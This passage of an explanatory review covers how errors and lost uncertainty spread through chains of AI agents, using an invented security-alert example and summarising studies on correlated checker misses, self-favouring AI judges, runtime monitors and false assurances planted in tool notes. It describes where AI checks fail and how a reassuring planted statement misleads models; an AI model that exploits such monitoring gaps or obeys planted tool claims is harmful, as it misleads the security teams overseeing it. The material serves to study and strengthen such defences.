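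### Tracing a claim's ancestry

The defence that Xie and colleagues propose is a layer of software that reads every message before the next agent receives it. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a graph of earlier claims, which records where each one came from and which others support or contradict it.
3. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones and blocks claims that contradict them. It treats the rest as uncertain and, depending on the setting, either tags them or checks them against outside evidence.
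4. It returns blocked claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version.

The success rate is the share of runs whose final output did not contain the planted error. It was 0.32 when each agent reviewed its own output before sending it, 0.89 with the fastest setting of the new layer and 0.94 with the strictest. In a separate test with no defence, it was about 0.02. The rate doesn't measure whether the final output was otherwise correct or useful.

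Protection was also uneven and slowed the work. On data-analysis tasks in LangGraph, the fastest setting succeeded in only 20% of runs when the false claim invoked company policy. Tasks took an average of 101 seconds with self-review, 150 with the fastest setting and 215 with the strictest, which also used more than four times as much text as self-review. Detecting false claims without blocking them achieved almost nothing. When Xie and colleagues removed only the blocking step, the success rate dropped to 3.1%.

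The method can fail if it confirms a false claim. In the payroll example, the layer might check the lookup's claim against the same faulty outside record and mark it as confirmed. It would then pass later statements that agree with the claim. If the log reader reported that nobody in the company had installed the program, and concluded that the address couldn't be a vendor's, the layer might block this correct conclusion because it contradicts a confirmed claim. The graph would still be useful to an analyst who opened it, because it would show that the whole case depends on one lookup.

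### Predicting how far an error will spread

Planting an error in every possible place and running the whole chain each time is slow. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, REPA, which measures how each agent responds to errors and uses those measurements to predict how the whole workflow will behave.

REPA begins with pairs of runs on the same question, one clean and one with a planted error. At every agent, an AI judge compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much the agent's input and output differ between them on four kinds of error. The clean run doesn't have to be correct, because REPA measures the difference the planted error makes.

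REPA then fits two relationships for each agent. One describes how the difference in the agent's input arises from the planted error and from differences in upstream outputs. The other describes how much of that input difference reaches the agent's own output. For a single kind of error, they are

input difference = a · source error + b · upstream output difference

output difference = m · input difference

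With four kinds of error, the terms a, b and m become tables of numbers, so one kind of error upstream can predict another kind downstream. REPA predicts the final output by working through the agents in order and feeding each predicted output into the next calculation.

In an example with two agents, each passes on half of any error in its input (m = 0.5). Agent 1 receives the source error in full. Agent 2's input error is 0.6 times agent 1's output error plus 0.4 times any source error that reaches agent 2 directly.

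If an error of size 1 reaches only agent 1, that agent's output error is 0.5. Agent 2's input error is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, and its output error is 0.15. If the same error reaches both agents, agent 2's input error is 0.30 + 0.40, or 0.70, and the chain ends with an error of 0.35. Of that, 0.20 comes from the direct route and 0.15 from the route through agent 1.

A designer can also use this calculation to decide which agent to improve. If the error reaches both agents, halving agent 1's response to it lowers the final error from 0.35 to 0.275. Halving agent 2's response instead lowers the final error further, to 0.175, because both routes pass through agent 2.

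Yu and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models in six workflows, including a simple sequence, a debate and a network in which agents exchange messages. When every agent received the planted error through the shared input, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model had the highest accuracy on clean inputs in every workflow but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

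The losses from a single affected agent were probably small because the other agents still had uncorrupted information. In the payroll case, the mistake also starts at one agent, the lookup, but later systems lack that protection if the lookup is their only source for who owns the address. A false entry in a threat database that several agents consult would be closer to the shared-input condition from the start.

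REPA was good at ranking conditions by how strongly errors spread through them. Its rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.84. Direct regression, which predicts the final error from the source error in a single step, averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. A designer could use REPA to choose which of two workflows spreads errors less, but not to estimate reliably how large an error will be.

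A variant of REPA can also search for the source of a fault by subtracting the decline each agent inherited from upstream. For example, if agent 1's performance falls by 0.6 and agent 2's by 0.7, and agent 2 normally inherits all of agent 1's decline, then only 0.1 of agent 2's decline is its own. Agent 1 is therefore the more likely source, even though agent 2's performance fell further.

This approach found the faulty agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at local changes, and the false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%. But Yu and colleagues created the fault in this test by disabling an agent so that it returned a placeholder instead of an answer. A missing answer is much easier to notice than a fluent false one, so the 77% figure doesn't measure how often the method would trace a bad recommendation back to the lookup.

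REPA is also useful for choosing where to intervene. Giving retrieved documents to one agent chosen with REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more text. These runs had clean inputs, so unlike the accuracy losses above, the gain doesn't depend on planted errors.

The evidence covers question answering with models from one family, and AI judges made the measurements. The main judge's scores agreed well with those of two stronger models on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on hallucinations (0.60). The prediction results came from an earlier scoring procedure in which the judge was told about the planted error and instructed not to treat that information as evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their later check of the judge does not validate those older measurements.

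A SOC could apply the method to old alerts by planting a false lookup result and comparing the runs with and without it. It couldn't make this comparison on a live alert, because nobody knows which of the alert's facts are false. REPA could show the team in advance that its chain is vulnerable to lookup errors, but an analyst couldn't use it to detect a wrong lookup in a live alert.

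## Whether a second AI system catches the first one's error

An obvious way to catch the lookup's mistake in a live alert is to have another AI system check it. A model can read every case within seconds, which no team of analysts can do, and even an imperfect checker can be useful. If one checker misses 10% of upstream errors and a second misses 10% of those the first missed, only 1% survive.

The 1% figure holds only if the checkers' misses are independent, meaning that an error one checker misses is no harder than usual for the other to catch. The misses of two language models may not be independent if the models learned from much the same text and read the same faulty summary.

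### What shared misses do to the arithmetic

Let q be the share of errors that each checker misses. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that gets past both is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The pair lets through 5.5 times as many errors as it would if the two systems' failures were independent.

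The formula also gives the share of the first checker's misses that the second one catches, which is (1 − q)(1 − ρ). A second checker that catches 90% of errors when tested alone would also catch 90% of the first one's misses if the two checkers' misses were independent, but only 45% if ρ were 0.5.

The formula is equivalent to ρq + (1 − ρ)q². With ρ at 0.5, this is the same as the second checker copying the first one's verdict half the time and judging independently the other half. A third checker that copied on the same occasions would lower the share of surviving errors only from 5.5% to 5.05%, and no number of more such checkers could bring it below 5%.

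Correlation can therefore matter more than the quality of each checker. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors let only 4% through if their misses are independent, compared with 5.5% for the two stronger checkers with correlated misses.

A security team could estimate ρ, the correlation between two checkers' misses, from old cases with known errors. Suppose both checkers review the same 1,000 errors and each misses 100. If their misses are independent, they should both miss about 10 of the same errors. If they both miss the same 55, ρ is 0.5. The estimate holds only for errors like those in the old cases, and a new kind of attack could produce a different value.

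Shared sources also make errors correlated. If two very different models both query the same faulty record about the internet address, both will get the wrong owner. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests of REPA, where an error in the input shared by all agents reduced accuracy far more than an error at a single agent.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, from the company HuggingFace, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

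When two models both answered a question wrongly on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

These percentages can't replace ρ in the formula because they leave out how often both models are wrong. They do indicate how often comparing the two answers would expose a shared failure. When two models on Helm were both wrong, their answers differed only 40% of the time, and without an answer key, a difference is the only sign of error a comparison can give. In triage, if the only options are to close the case or escalate it, two wrong recommendations must be identical, so comparing them gives no warning.

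The value of buying the checker from another company varied. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement on errors, and a shared base architecture with about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression implies that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two accurate models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing an error. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

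Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that comes closer to ρ. Two models with 90% accuracy will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The researchers therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

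Their full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option. When two equally accurate systems choose between two options and only their final answers are used, the result is exactly ρ.

The researchers then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, because better models also resemble good judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, but the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

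The likely reason is that a judge with no answer key compares an answer with the one it would have given, so it approves mistakes it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked down right answers to questions the judges got wrong. That is another reason not to keep an old checker after upgrading the system it checks.

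Goel and colleagues also report that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies used exam-style questions and models from early 2025 or earlier, and neither gives a value of ρ for security alerts. Still, a team has little evidence for assuming that ρ is zero.

### Checking by exchanging reasoning

Seeing how the first system reached its answer may help a checker, since a weak argument can reveal a wrong conclusion, but it may also mislead the checker if the argument is wrong but fluent. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) counted both outcomes on quiz questions, some of them about cybersecurity and computer networking. Two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, first answered alone. Each then read the other's reasoning and answered again, and a third model, Llama 3.2, gave a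 final verdict.

On the 58 cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers after reading Gemma-2's reasoning and changed only one right answer to a wrong one, which raised its accuracy from 60% to 93%. Most of that gain brought it level with Gemma-2, the better model, which had 51 of the 58 right on its own. After the exchange, Gemma-2 had 54 right, with five corrections and two new errors. The third model's verdict was right on 55.

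On the 98 networking questions, the exchange of arguments made Gemma-2 slightly less accurate. It corrected five of its nine wrong answers but changed six of its 89 right answers to wrong ones. Llama's final verdict was right on 87 questions, two fewer than Gemma-2 alone, so the three-model system was less accurate than its best member. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

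The corrections may not all be due to the other model's reasoning, because a model can also improve its answer when it gets a second attempt. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) describes a protocol that separates the two effects. It freezes each model's initial solution, then has the model revise it once with another model's message and once without. The difference between the two revisions is the effect of the message. Sakib and Das did not include a revision without a message, so their counts can't separate the effect of the advice from that of a second attempt.

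They also propose a runtime monitor, meaning software that watches the exchange while it is still going on. It compares the two models' written reasoning and calculates

distance = 1 − similarity

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. A large distance suggests that the models relied on different evidence or assumptions, so the case deserves attention before the system settles on an answer. Sakib and Das report no detection rate for this monitor, and its design has an obvious gap. If two systems share an error, their reasoning will probably be similar and the distance small. In the update-server variant, both the log reader and the recommender could argue from the vendor's supposed ownership of the address, and the monitor would see agreement.

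### The 17-fold amplification figure

In some designs, a coordinating agent reviews every worker's output. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently, but only 4.4-fold under central coordination. These widely quoted numbers seem to show how much central review helps. The April 2026 version of the paper covers 260 configurations of models, tasks and team designs, with tasks ranging from financial analysis and web research to software repair.

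The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, several agents work in parallel and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised design, agents debate one another. The hybrid design combines a coordinator with some debate between agents.

Agents in the independent design never read each other's work, so they don't form a chain and an error can't pass from one to the next. The 17.2 figure therefore doesn't measure what happens to a false lookup result over several hand-offs.

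The figure is a trace-level estimate, derived from the text the agents produced while working. The researchers define it as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so it doesn't count wrong answers. Its value is hard to reconcile with that definition. Elsewhere, the paper puts coordination failures in the independent design at 0% because its agents don't coordinate.

The paper reports a much smaller increase in the share of tasks that fail, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. Its average success rates imply an even smaller increase for most designs. The last column of the table shows each design's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

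| Design | Trace-level factor | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The decentralised teams solved the most tasks, although their trace-level factor was nearly twice that of the centralised teams. In the researchers' statistical model, the factor did not significantly predict performance once they had accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.658). This is only weak evidence that amplification is harmless, because the factor and several other features in the model each have only one value per design, which makes their effects very hard to separate. An interaction between the factor and how well a single agent does on the task was significant before correction for multiple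 tests (p = 0.022).

Checking did reduce some kinds of error. The designs with a coordinator or a debate produced 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while the independent design produced 4.6% more. The coordinator helped most with lost context, where an agent leaves out something already established, as the summariser does with the program's name. The rate of such omissions was 24.1% in the independent design and 8.3% in the centralised one.

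One likely reason the centralised teams solved no more tasks than a single agent is that they used much of their reasoning budget, which was the same for all designs, on communication. They took about 28 turns per task, compared with seven for a single agent. The result also depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, central coordination raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, it cut the rate from 57% to 28%. Alert triage includes both kinds of work. Agents can look up an address and read a server's logs in parallel, but they need the results before they can decide what the hourly connections mean.

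The researchers also tried mixing models within a team, which should make errors less correlated. In a small set of tests on web research, centralised teams with mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger member. A different model may make different errors, but if it is also weaker, adding it can make the team worse overall.

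### False assurances and false alarms in code audits

Unlike these studies, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) planted false security evidence to see whether a model would question it. The test covered the part of security work where software is easiest to check. Language models had to decide whether pieces of C and C++ code contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Each model also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The downstream system in this two-step chain still has all the original evidence, because the code is in its input.

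The code came from 916 pairs of functions (self-contained pieces of a program). Each pair contained a version with a known flaw and the version after the developers had fixed it. The study ran 16,572 audits with 11 configurations of models from four Chinese vendors.

The analyser listed risky operations, such as reading from a position in an array. For each one it stated which safety checks protected the operation and which were missing. Liu and Gao then falsified some of these notes in two ways:

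- A false assurance told the model that a missing check was present in the flawed version. One such note claimed that the code tested for a negative number at line 12, although line 12 did nothing except return an error code.
- A false alarm told the model that the fixed version lacked a check that it did contain.

The main comparisons are between false notes and true notes about the same operations in the same functions. Any difference in the verdicts therefore comes from whether the notes were true, not from having notes or from attention to a particular line.

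In the two most fully tested configurations, showing every true note raised accuracy by only 2 points. False assurances reduced the share of flaws that DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found from 75% with true notes to 64%. It missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes and found one that it had missed. Four of seven other models also found significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, and the two largest drops were 19 points each.

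False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations, and sometimes they raised it. The model deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. The alarm apparently led the model to the flagged line, where it found the supposedly missing check.

Accuracy alone can hide how much a model follows its notes. One that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to be alarmed further, so it looks immune. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in the direction of its own claim:

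assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

For the seven further models, the average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, so on average false alarms moved verdicts in the opposite direction to the one intended. The average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry. The researchers wrote down this hypothesis and their planned analysis before running these models, although no outside party confirmed the date.

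The models' written answers suggest that this happens because being told a check is missing prompts a model to look for it, while being told the check exists makes looking seem unnecessary. At least 80% of deepseek-chat's answers disputed a false alarm, but only 28% disputed a false assurance, by a word-matching count that misses some disputes. Liu and Gao compare this to automation bias in people, but say their data are consistent with this explanation and don't prove it.

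Lack of ability explains only part of the difference. When the researchers explicitly asked deepseek-chat to test each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It did somewhat worse on functions with several false assurances, where it had to refute every one. Showing that a check is absent requires reading all the code that could contain it, which is harder than pointing to a check that exists.

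Some features of the study may have inflated the effect. The instructions described the analysis as exact for the code, which could have made every model more likely to accept it than the output of a tool with a known error rate. This can't explain the asymmetry, since the same description accompanied the false alarms. Most configurations also ran without extended reasoning. Of the two that used it, one showed no loss from false assurances and the other showed a 14-point drop, on only 29 functions. The study may also have understated the effect, because a model could refute each false note by reading the code, while real analysers may make mistakes that are harder to disprove.

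The size of the effect also varied between samples. Alibaba's qwen-plus lost almost nothing to false assurances in the first set of functions and 11 points in a later one. Deepseek-chat lost 11 points in the first set and 6 in the later one, though the 6-point loss was not significant. When the researchers pooled their samples afterwards, each model's loss was 8 points.

For the payroll server, the asymmetry would make the update-server variant more dangerous. The assurance that the address belongs to a software vendor offers an innocent explanation for the hourly connections, and a log reader that accepts it has no reason to check why nobody installed the program that opened them. In the criminal-group variant, the lookup raises an alarm, and a log reader that reacted as most of these models did would look for evidence against it and find that the program is the company's own payroll software.

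In both variants, the recommender is in a worse position than the models in the code audits, which could dismiss a false alarm because they could see the evidence against it. The recommender has only the summary. An attacker who plants a reassuring statement in a tool's output exploits the same readiness to accept assurances.

### Checking each claim in a separate step

Liu and Gao tried eight ways to make models question false assurances. The table gives the main results for deepseek-chat on flawed functions, as percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with showing the same false notes plainly.

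| Change | While developing the remedy | On new functions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 | – |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 | +8, not significant |
| Print the cited line of code beside the note | no effect | – |
| Have the model reach a verdict before it sees the notes | +5 | – |
| Check claims in a separate call and remove refuted ones | +6 | – |
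| Check claims in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | +13 | +12, significant |

With the rewording, which was almost free, accuracy under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%, and the result easily passed a strict significance test. On 66 new functions, the improvement was only 8 points and could have been chance. The researchers had picked the best of several instructions using the same functions on which they measured the improvement, which tends to overstate it. A SOC that tunes its prompts on last month's alerts runs the same risk.

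Printing the cited line beside the false claim also failed. The line contradicted the claim, but the models still didn't use it. Removing all assurances did not help the models find the flaws that false assurances had hidden, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the assurances were true.

A separate check worked better. In one call, the model received the code and a list of the analyser's claims, and had to mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quote the deciding line. In a second call, it audited the function using the lists of confirmed and refuted claims. On new functions, deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, as it caught 23 flaws it had missed before and missed six it had caught before (p = 0.002). Its accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, accuracy under false assurances rose by 6 points and detection of flaws with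 true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was significant.

The remedy here was to change the question. It didn't depend on a second model with different blind spots, because deepseek-chat checked its own tool's claims. An auditor judging a whole function can skip a claim that seems settled, but a checker asked only to confirm or refute that claim can't. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a checker that works from the original evidence does much better than one that sees only the previous output.

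The separate check wrongly refuted 45% of the analyser's true warnings, but only 2% of its true assurances. After such an error, the audit would receive a true warning marked as unreliable, which is in effect a false assurance. Overall accuracy with true notes didn't fall in the test, perhaps because the audit could still read the code. A recommender that sees only the checker's verdict would not have the code to check against.

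Applying this remedy to the payroll example would mean asking a separate system one narrow question about the lookup's claim: does this address belong to a software vendor? That system would need the program's name and a second registry of internet addresses that doesn't copy its entries from the first, so the check would have to come before the summariser's hand-off.

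## How doubt gets lost between systems

Checking every claim in a separate step takes time, and the checker in Liu and Gao's tests wrongly refuted almost half of the true warnings. A chain could focus its checks on doubtful claims if each hand-off included the upstream system's confidence in them, but many hand-offs include only the claims themselves.

In the payroll example, the lookup fills in one field, the owner of the internet address. The evidence may be strong for one owner or weak for several. The table compares two invented lookups. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same percentages for an agent that must choose between three search queries.

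| Possible owner | Confident lookup | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | 95% | 36% |
| Criminal group | 3% | 34% |
| Payment service | 2% | 30% |
| **Field passed on** | Software vendor | Software vendor |

After the near-tie, the field is more likely wrong than right. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the options. It is 0.33 bits for the confident lookup and 1.58 bits for the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options. Both values drop to zero when the field holds a single name.

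No later calculation based on the field alone can distinguish the two cases, because its input is identical in both. A downstream system could still discover the problem from other evidence, but it would have to investigate the address again, and nothing in the field indicates that it should.

### Why structured outputs hide doubt

Shi, Zhang and colleagues call this failure confidence laundering. An upstream system makes an uncertain decision, the hand-off turns it into a clean, valid-looking output, and later systems rely on that output more than the evidence warrants. This can happen even if no system overstates its confidence.

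Doubt gets lost partly because of the output format. A tool call needs one tool and one set of arguments, a search engine needs one query, and a form usually has room for one value per field. Programmers choose these formats so that the next system can use the output immediately, but the formats leave no room for the second-best answer. A correctly formatted value also looks verified, even though only its format was checked.

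Doubt can also get lost in ordinary sentences. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks for the birthplace of the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight*. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The next agent can't tell from this that the question was ambiguous.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* is a position paper, and its experiments are small. One tested several language models downstream, and all were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal from upstream. But a signal that lowered a model's confidence in everything would also reduce overconfidence, so this result doesn't show that the models made better decisions.

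Another experiment tested how much doubt different hand-offs preserve. A very small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times using a web search. If its answers varied enough in meaning, the researchers labelled the question uncertain. They then tried to predict that label from what the model might pass on. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random uncertain question above a random certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

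| What the model passes on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and information from the hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it produces text, preserved the most information about uncertainty, followed by a written description and then a score. The accuracy figures are harder to judge because about 79% of the questions counted as uncertain under the paper's strict threshold. If the test questions had the same mix, always answering "uncertain" would have been as accurate as using the written description.

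A question's official difficulty could not replace any of these signals. The model was uncertain on 78% of the easy questions, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose attaching information from the hidden state to the hand-off. The simplest version condenses it into a risk score. A fuller version adds a few lists of numbers to the next model's input, and the fullest gives that model part of the hidden state directly. They concede that this may require access to the models' internals and compatible systems at both ends, which could rule it out for chains that mix models or rent them from outside companies. Hidden states are also hard for people to interpret, so they recommend adding a readable summary when someone needs to inspect the case.

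Even the fullest version might not help with the payroll server. The experiment measured whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were wrong, and a lookup that copies a false outside record may return the same wrong answer every time, with no sign of uncertainty to pass on.

### What happens to hedges in prose

A written warning works with any language model, but the next system may rewrite it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied this in *Lost Before Translation* by passing a text through 100 fresh copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, as in the telephone game. Each copy saw only the latest version of the text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

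In one study, ten texts gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners in language that ranged from very hedged to absolutely certain. The researchers ran each text through 100 separate chains and scored its assertiveness from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and converged on about 4.4, while the variance between the texts fell by 98.5%. At the end, the originally assertive texts averaged 4.54 and the originally hedged ones 4.29, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the wording about how certain the source had been.

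Ghafouri and Ferrara measured assertiveness at every tenth hand-off, but the payroll chain has only a few. Their study of a short news article is more relevant to short chains. It tracked 26 details and found that hedges had a half-life of one hand-off, whereas the name of the city survived in every run. The article contained only two hedges, so the half-life is a rough estimate. One hedge was the word "likely" in a councilman's argument that the budget was likely to increase. Without it, the reader could be told that the budget would increase.

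Percentages also disappeared quickly, with about half lost within one to three hand-offs. Most percentages in this article were survey results rather than statements of confidence, but writing "70% likely" may still be no safer than writing "probably". Asking for a final version addressed to a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

People nevertheless found relayed texts more credible. About 200 participants for each type of content read either the originals or versions from the end of the chain. Agreement that the hedged text about sweeteners was appropriately confident rose from 3.72 to 4.74 out of 7, although the chain had added no new evidence. Readers of the original news article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version.

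All these chains used one model and one instruction. Asking for the important parts may encourage a model to drop qualifications, and telling every system in a chain to keep them might preserve more. Ghafouri and Ferrara leave that test to future work.

### What the last system's confidence measures

*Lost in Communication* (2026), a workshop paper, suggests that the usual methods of measuring uncertainty won't work at the end of a chain, where a designer might try them if doubt doesn't survive the hand-offs. In its experiment, a subagent answered a question and an orchestrator, or coordinating agent, relayed the answer. The researchers applied four standard estimators of uncertainty to both agents, using three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The tasks involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools.

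The two agents' uncertainty was only weakly correlated, even when the relayed content was fixed. The paper calls this loss of signal "vanishing uncertainty". A likely explanation is that the estimators measure a model's confidence in its own output. A summariser repeating that an address belongs to a vendor can be almost certain of its wording even when the evidence for that claim is weak.

The effect on a recommendation can be large. Suppose the lookup's claim is true 70% of the time. The recommender is right 95% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Overall, it is right with probability

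0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.665 + 0.030 = 0.695

The recommendation is therefore right about 70% of the time, but a recommender that treats the claim as certain would report 95%. This calculation is one step of the earlier recurrence for chains that recover from errors, with a starting accuracy of 0.70.

Nearly nine in ten wrong recommendations come from false claims by the lookup (0.27 out of 0.305). A recommender that is right 99% of the time on true claims would raise overall accuracy only to 72%, while making the lookup's claim 90% reliable would raise it to 86.5%.

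The recommender would be right 91% of the time after the confident lookup in the table above, but only 41% of the time after the near-tie. An analyst would see the same owner, recommendation and 95% figure in both cases.

### Adding up inherited uncertainty

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, propose a way to include upstream doubt in the final figure. They separate local uncertainty, the probability that a system makes an error of its own, from the uncertainty it inherits through its inputs. An output is right in their model only if the system makes no error of its own and accepts none from upstream. For a system with two inputs, this gives

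total = 1 − (1 − local) × (1 − acceptance₁ × total₁) × (1 − acceptance₂ × total₂)

Here total₁ is the total uncertainty of the first input, and acceptance₁ is the probability that the system accepts that input if it is wrong. Each further input adds another factor. The calculation follows the chain in order, so it can score each output while the chain is still running.

In the recommendation example, local uncertainty is 0.05 and the claim's uncertainty is 0.30. If the recommender accepts the claim completely, its total uncertainty is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.335. The true error rate was slightly lower, 0.305, because the formula doesn't account for correct recommendations that follow from false claims.

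Liu, Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a maths problem. Four painters each work three eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each of them works. The right answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four, with uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.30, while a third answered correctly with an uncertainty of 0.05. A summarising agent put its acceptance of the wrong answers at 0.90 each and of the right one at 0.30, and gave the wrong result with a local uncertainty of only 0.10. Its total uncertainty was

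1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.469

The researchers tested the method on maths questions, medical questions and programming tasks, using teams of four agents in three arrangements. They estimated local uncertainty either from the probabilities the model assigned to its words or by asking the model. In the main results for final answers, adding inherited uncertainty improved AUROC in 52 of 54 comparisons, with a median relative gain of 7.3%. AUROC here measures how well the method ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. With inherited uncertainty added, it ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.85.

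The median gain was 41% on the prediction rejection ratio, another measure, which reflects how well a team could remove errors by discarding the most uncertain answers first. Some of the relative gains are large because the original ratios were close to zero. For agents in the middle of the process, the average gains were 6.1% in AUROC and 47.6% in the rejection ratio.

The acceptance scores come from the models themselves, and they tracked how often errors spread. When an upstream answer was wrong, the next agent repeated the error in 5% of cases with the lowest scores and 97% of those with the highest. Yet setting every score to 1 in a test with Qwen3-8B usually made little difference, with AUROC falling by 0.015 or less in eight of nine comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including upstream uncertainty at all.

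The formula also treats errors from different inputs as independent, as Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lookup's claim has an uncertainty of 0.30, the log reader accepts it completely, and neither the log reader nor the summariser makes an error of its own. The summariser receives two inputs, each with an uncertainty of 0.30, so the formula gives 1 − 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.51. The true figure is 0.30, because both inputs depend on the same claim. The formula would also give 0.51 if two independent sources had confirmed each other, even though their agreement should make the summariser's statement less doubtful.

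A confident mistake at the start of the chain is still a problem. If each of five systems in a simple sequence reports 2% uncertainty about its own step, the combined uncertainty is below 10%, even when the lookup has copied a false record.

### Probabilities still need facts

Passing on a probability is more useful when it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the statement proves right. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) first uses an example to show what calibrated probabilities can add to a bare recommendation. Two agents hold different clues and must choose between two actions. The first clue shifts the probability of one action from 50% to 70% or 30%. The second clue shifts it by another 15 points and the third by 10.

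Suppose the first clue raises the probability to 70%. The agent with the second clue then arrives at either 85% or 55%, and recommends the same action in both cases. Its partner can't tell from the recommendation which way the second clue pointed, and needs to know this to interpret the third. When both later clues point against the first, which happens a quarter of the time, the agents settle on the action that is less likely to be right. They could avoid this mistake by exchanging exact probabilities.

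Real models report inexact probabilities. They may overstate their confidence or lean towards the previous agent's figure. When Shi, Hussing and colleagues had language models solve a maze together, each seeing a different view of it, exchanging uncorrected probabilities often worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. Correcting the probabilities for the models' biases consistently improved the results.

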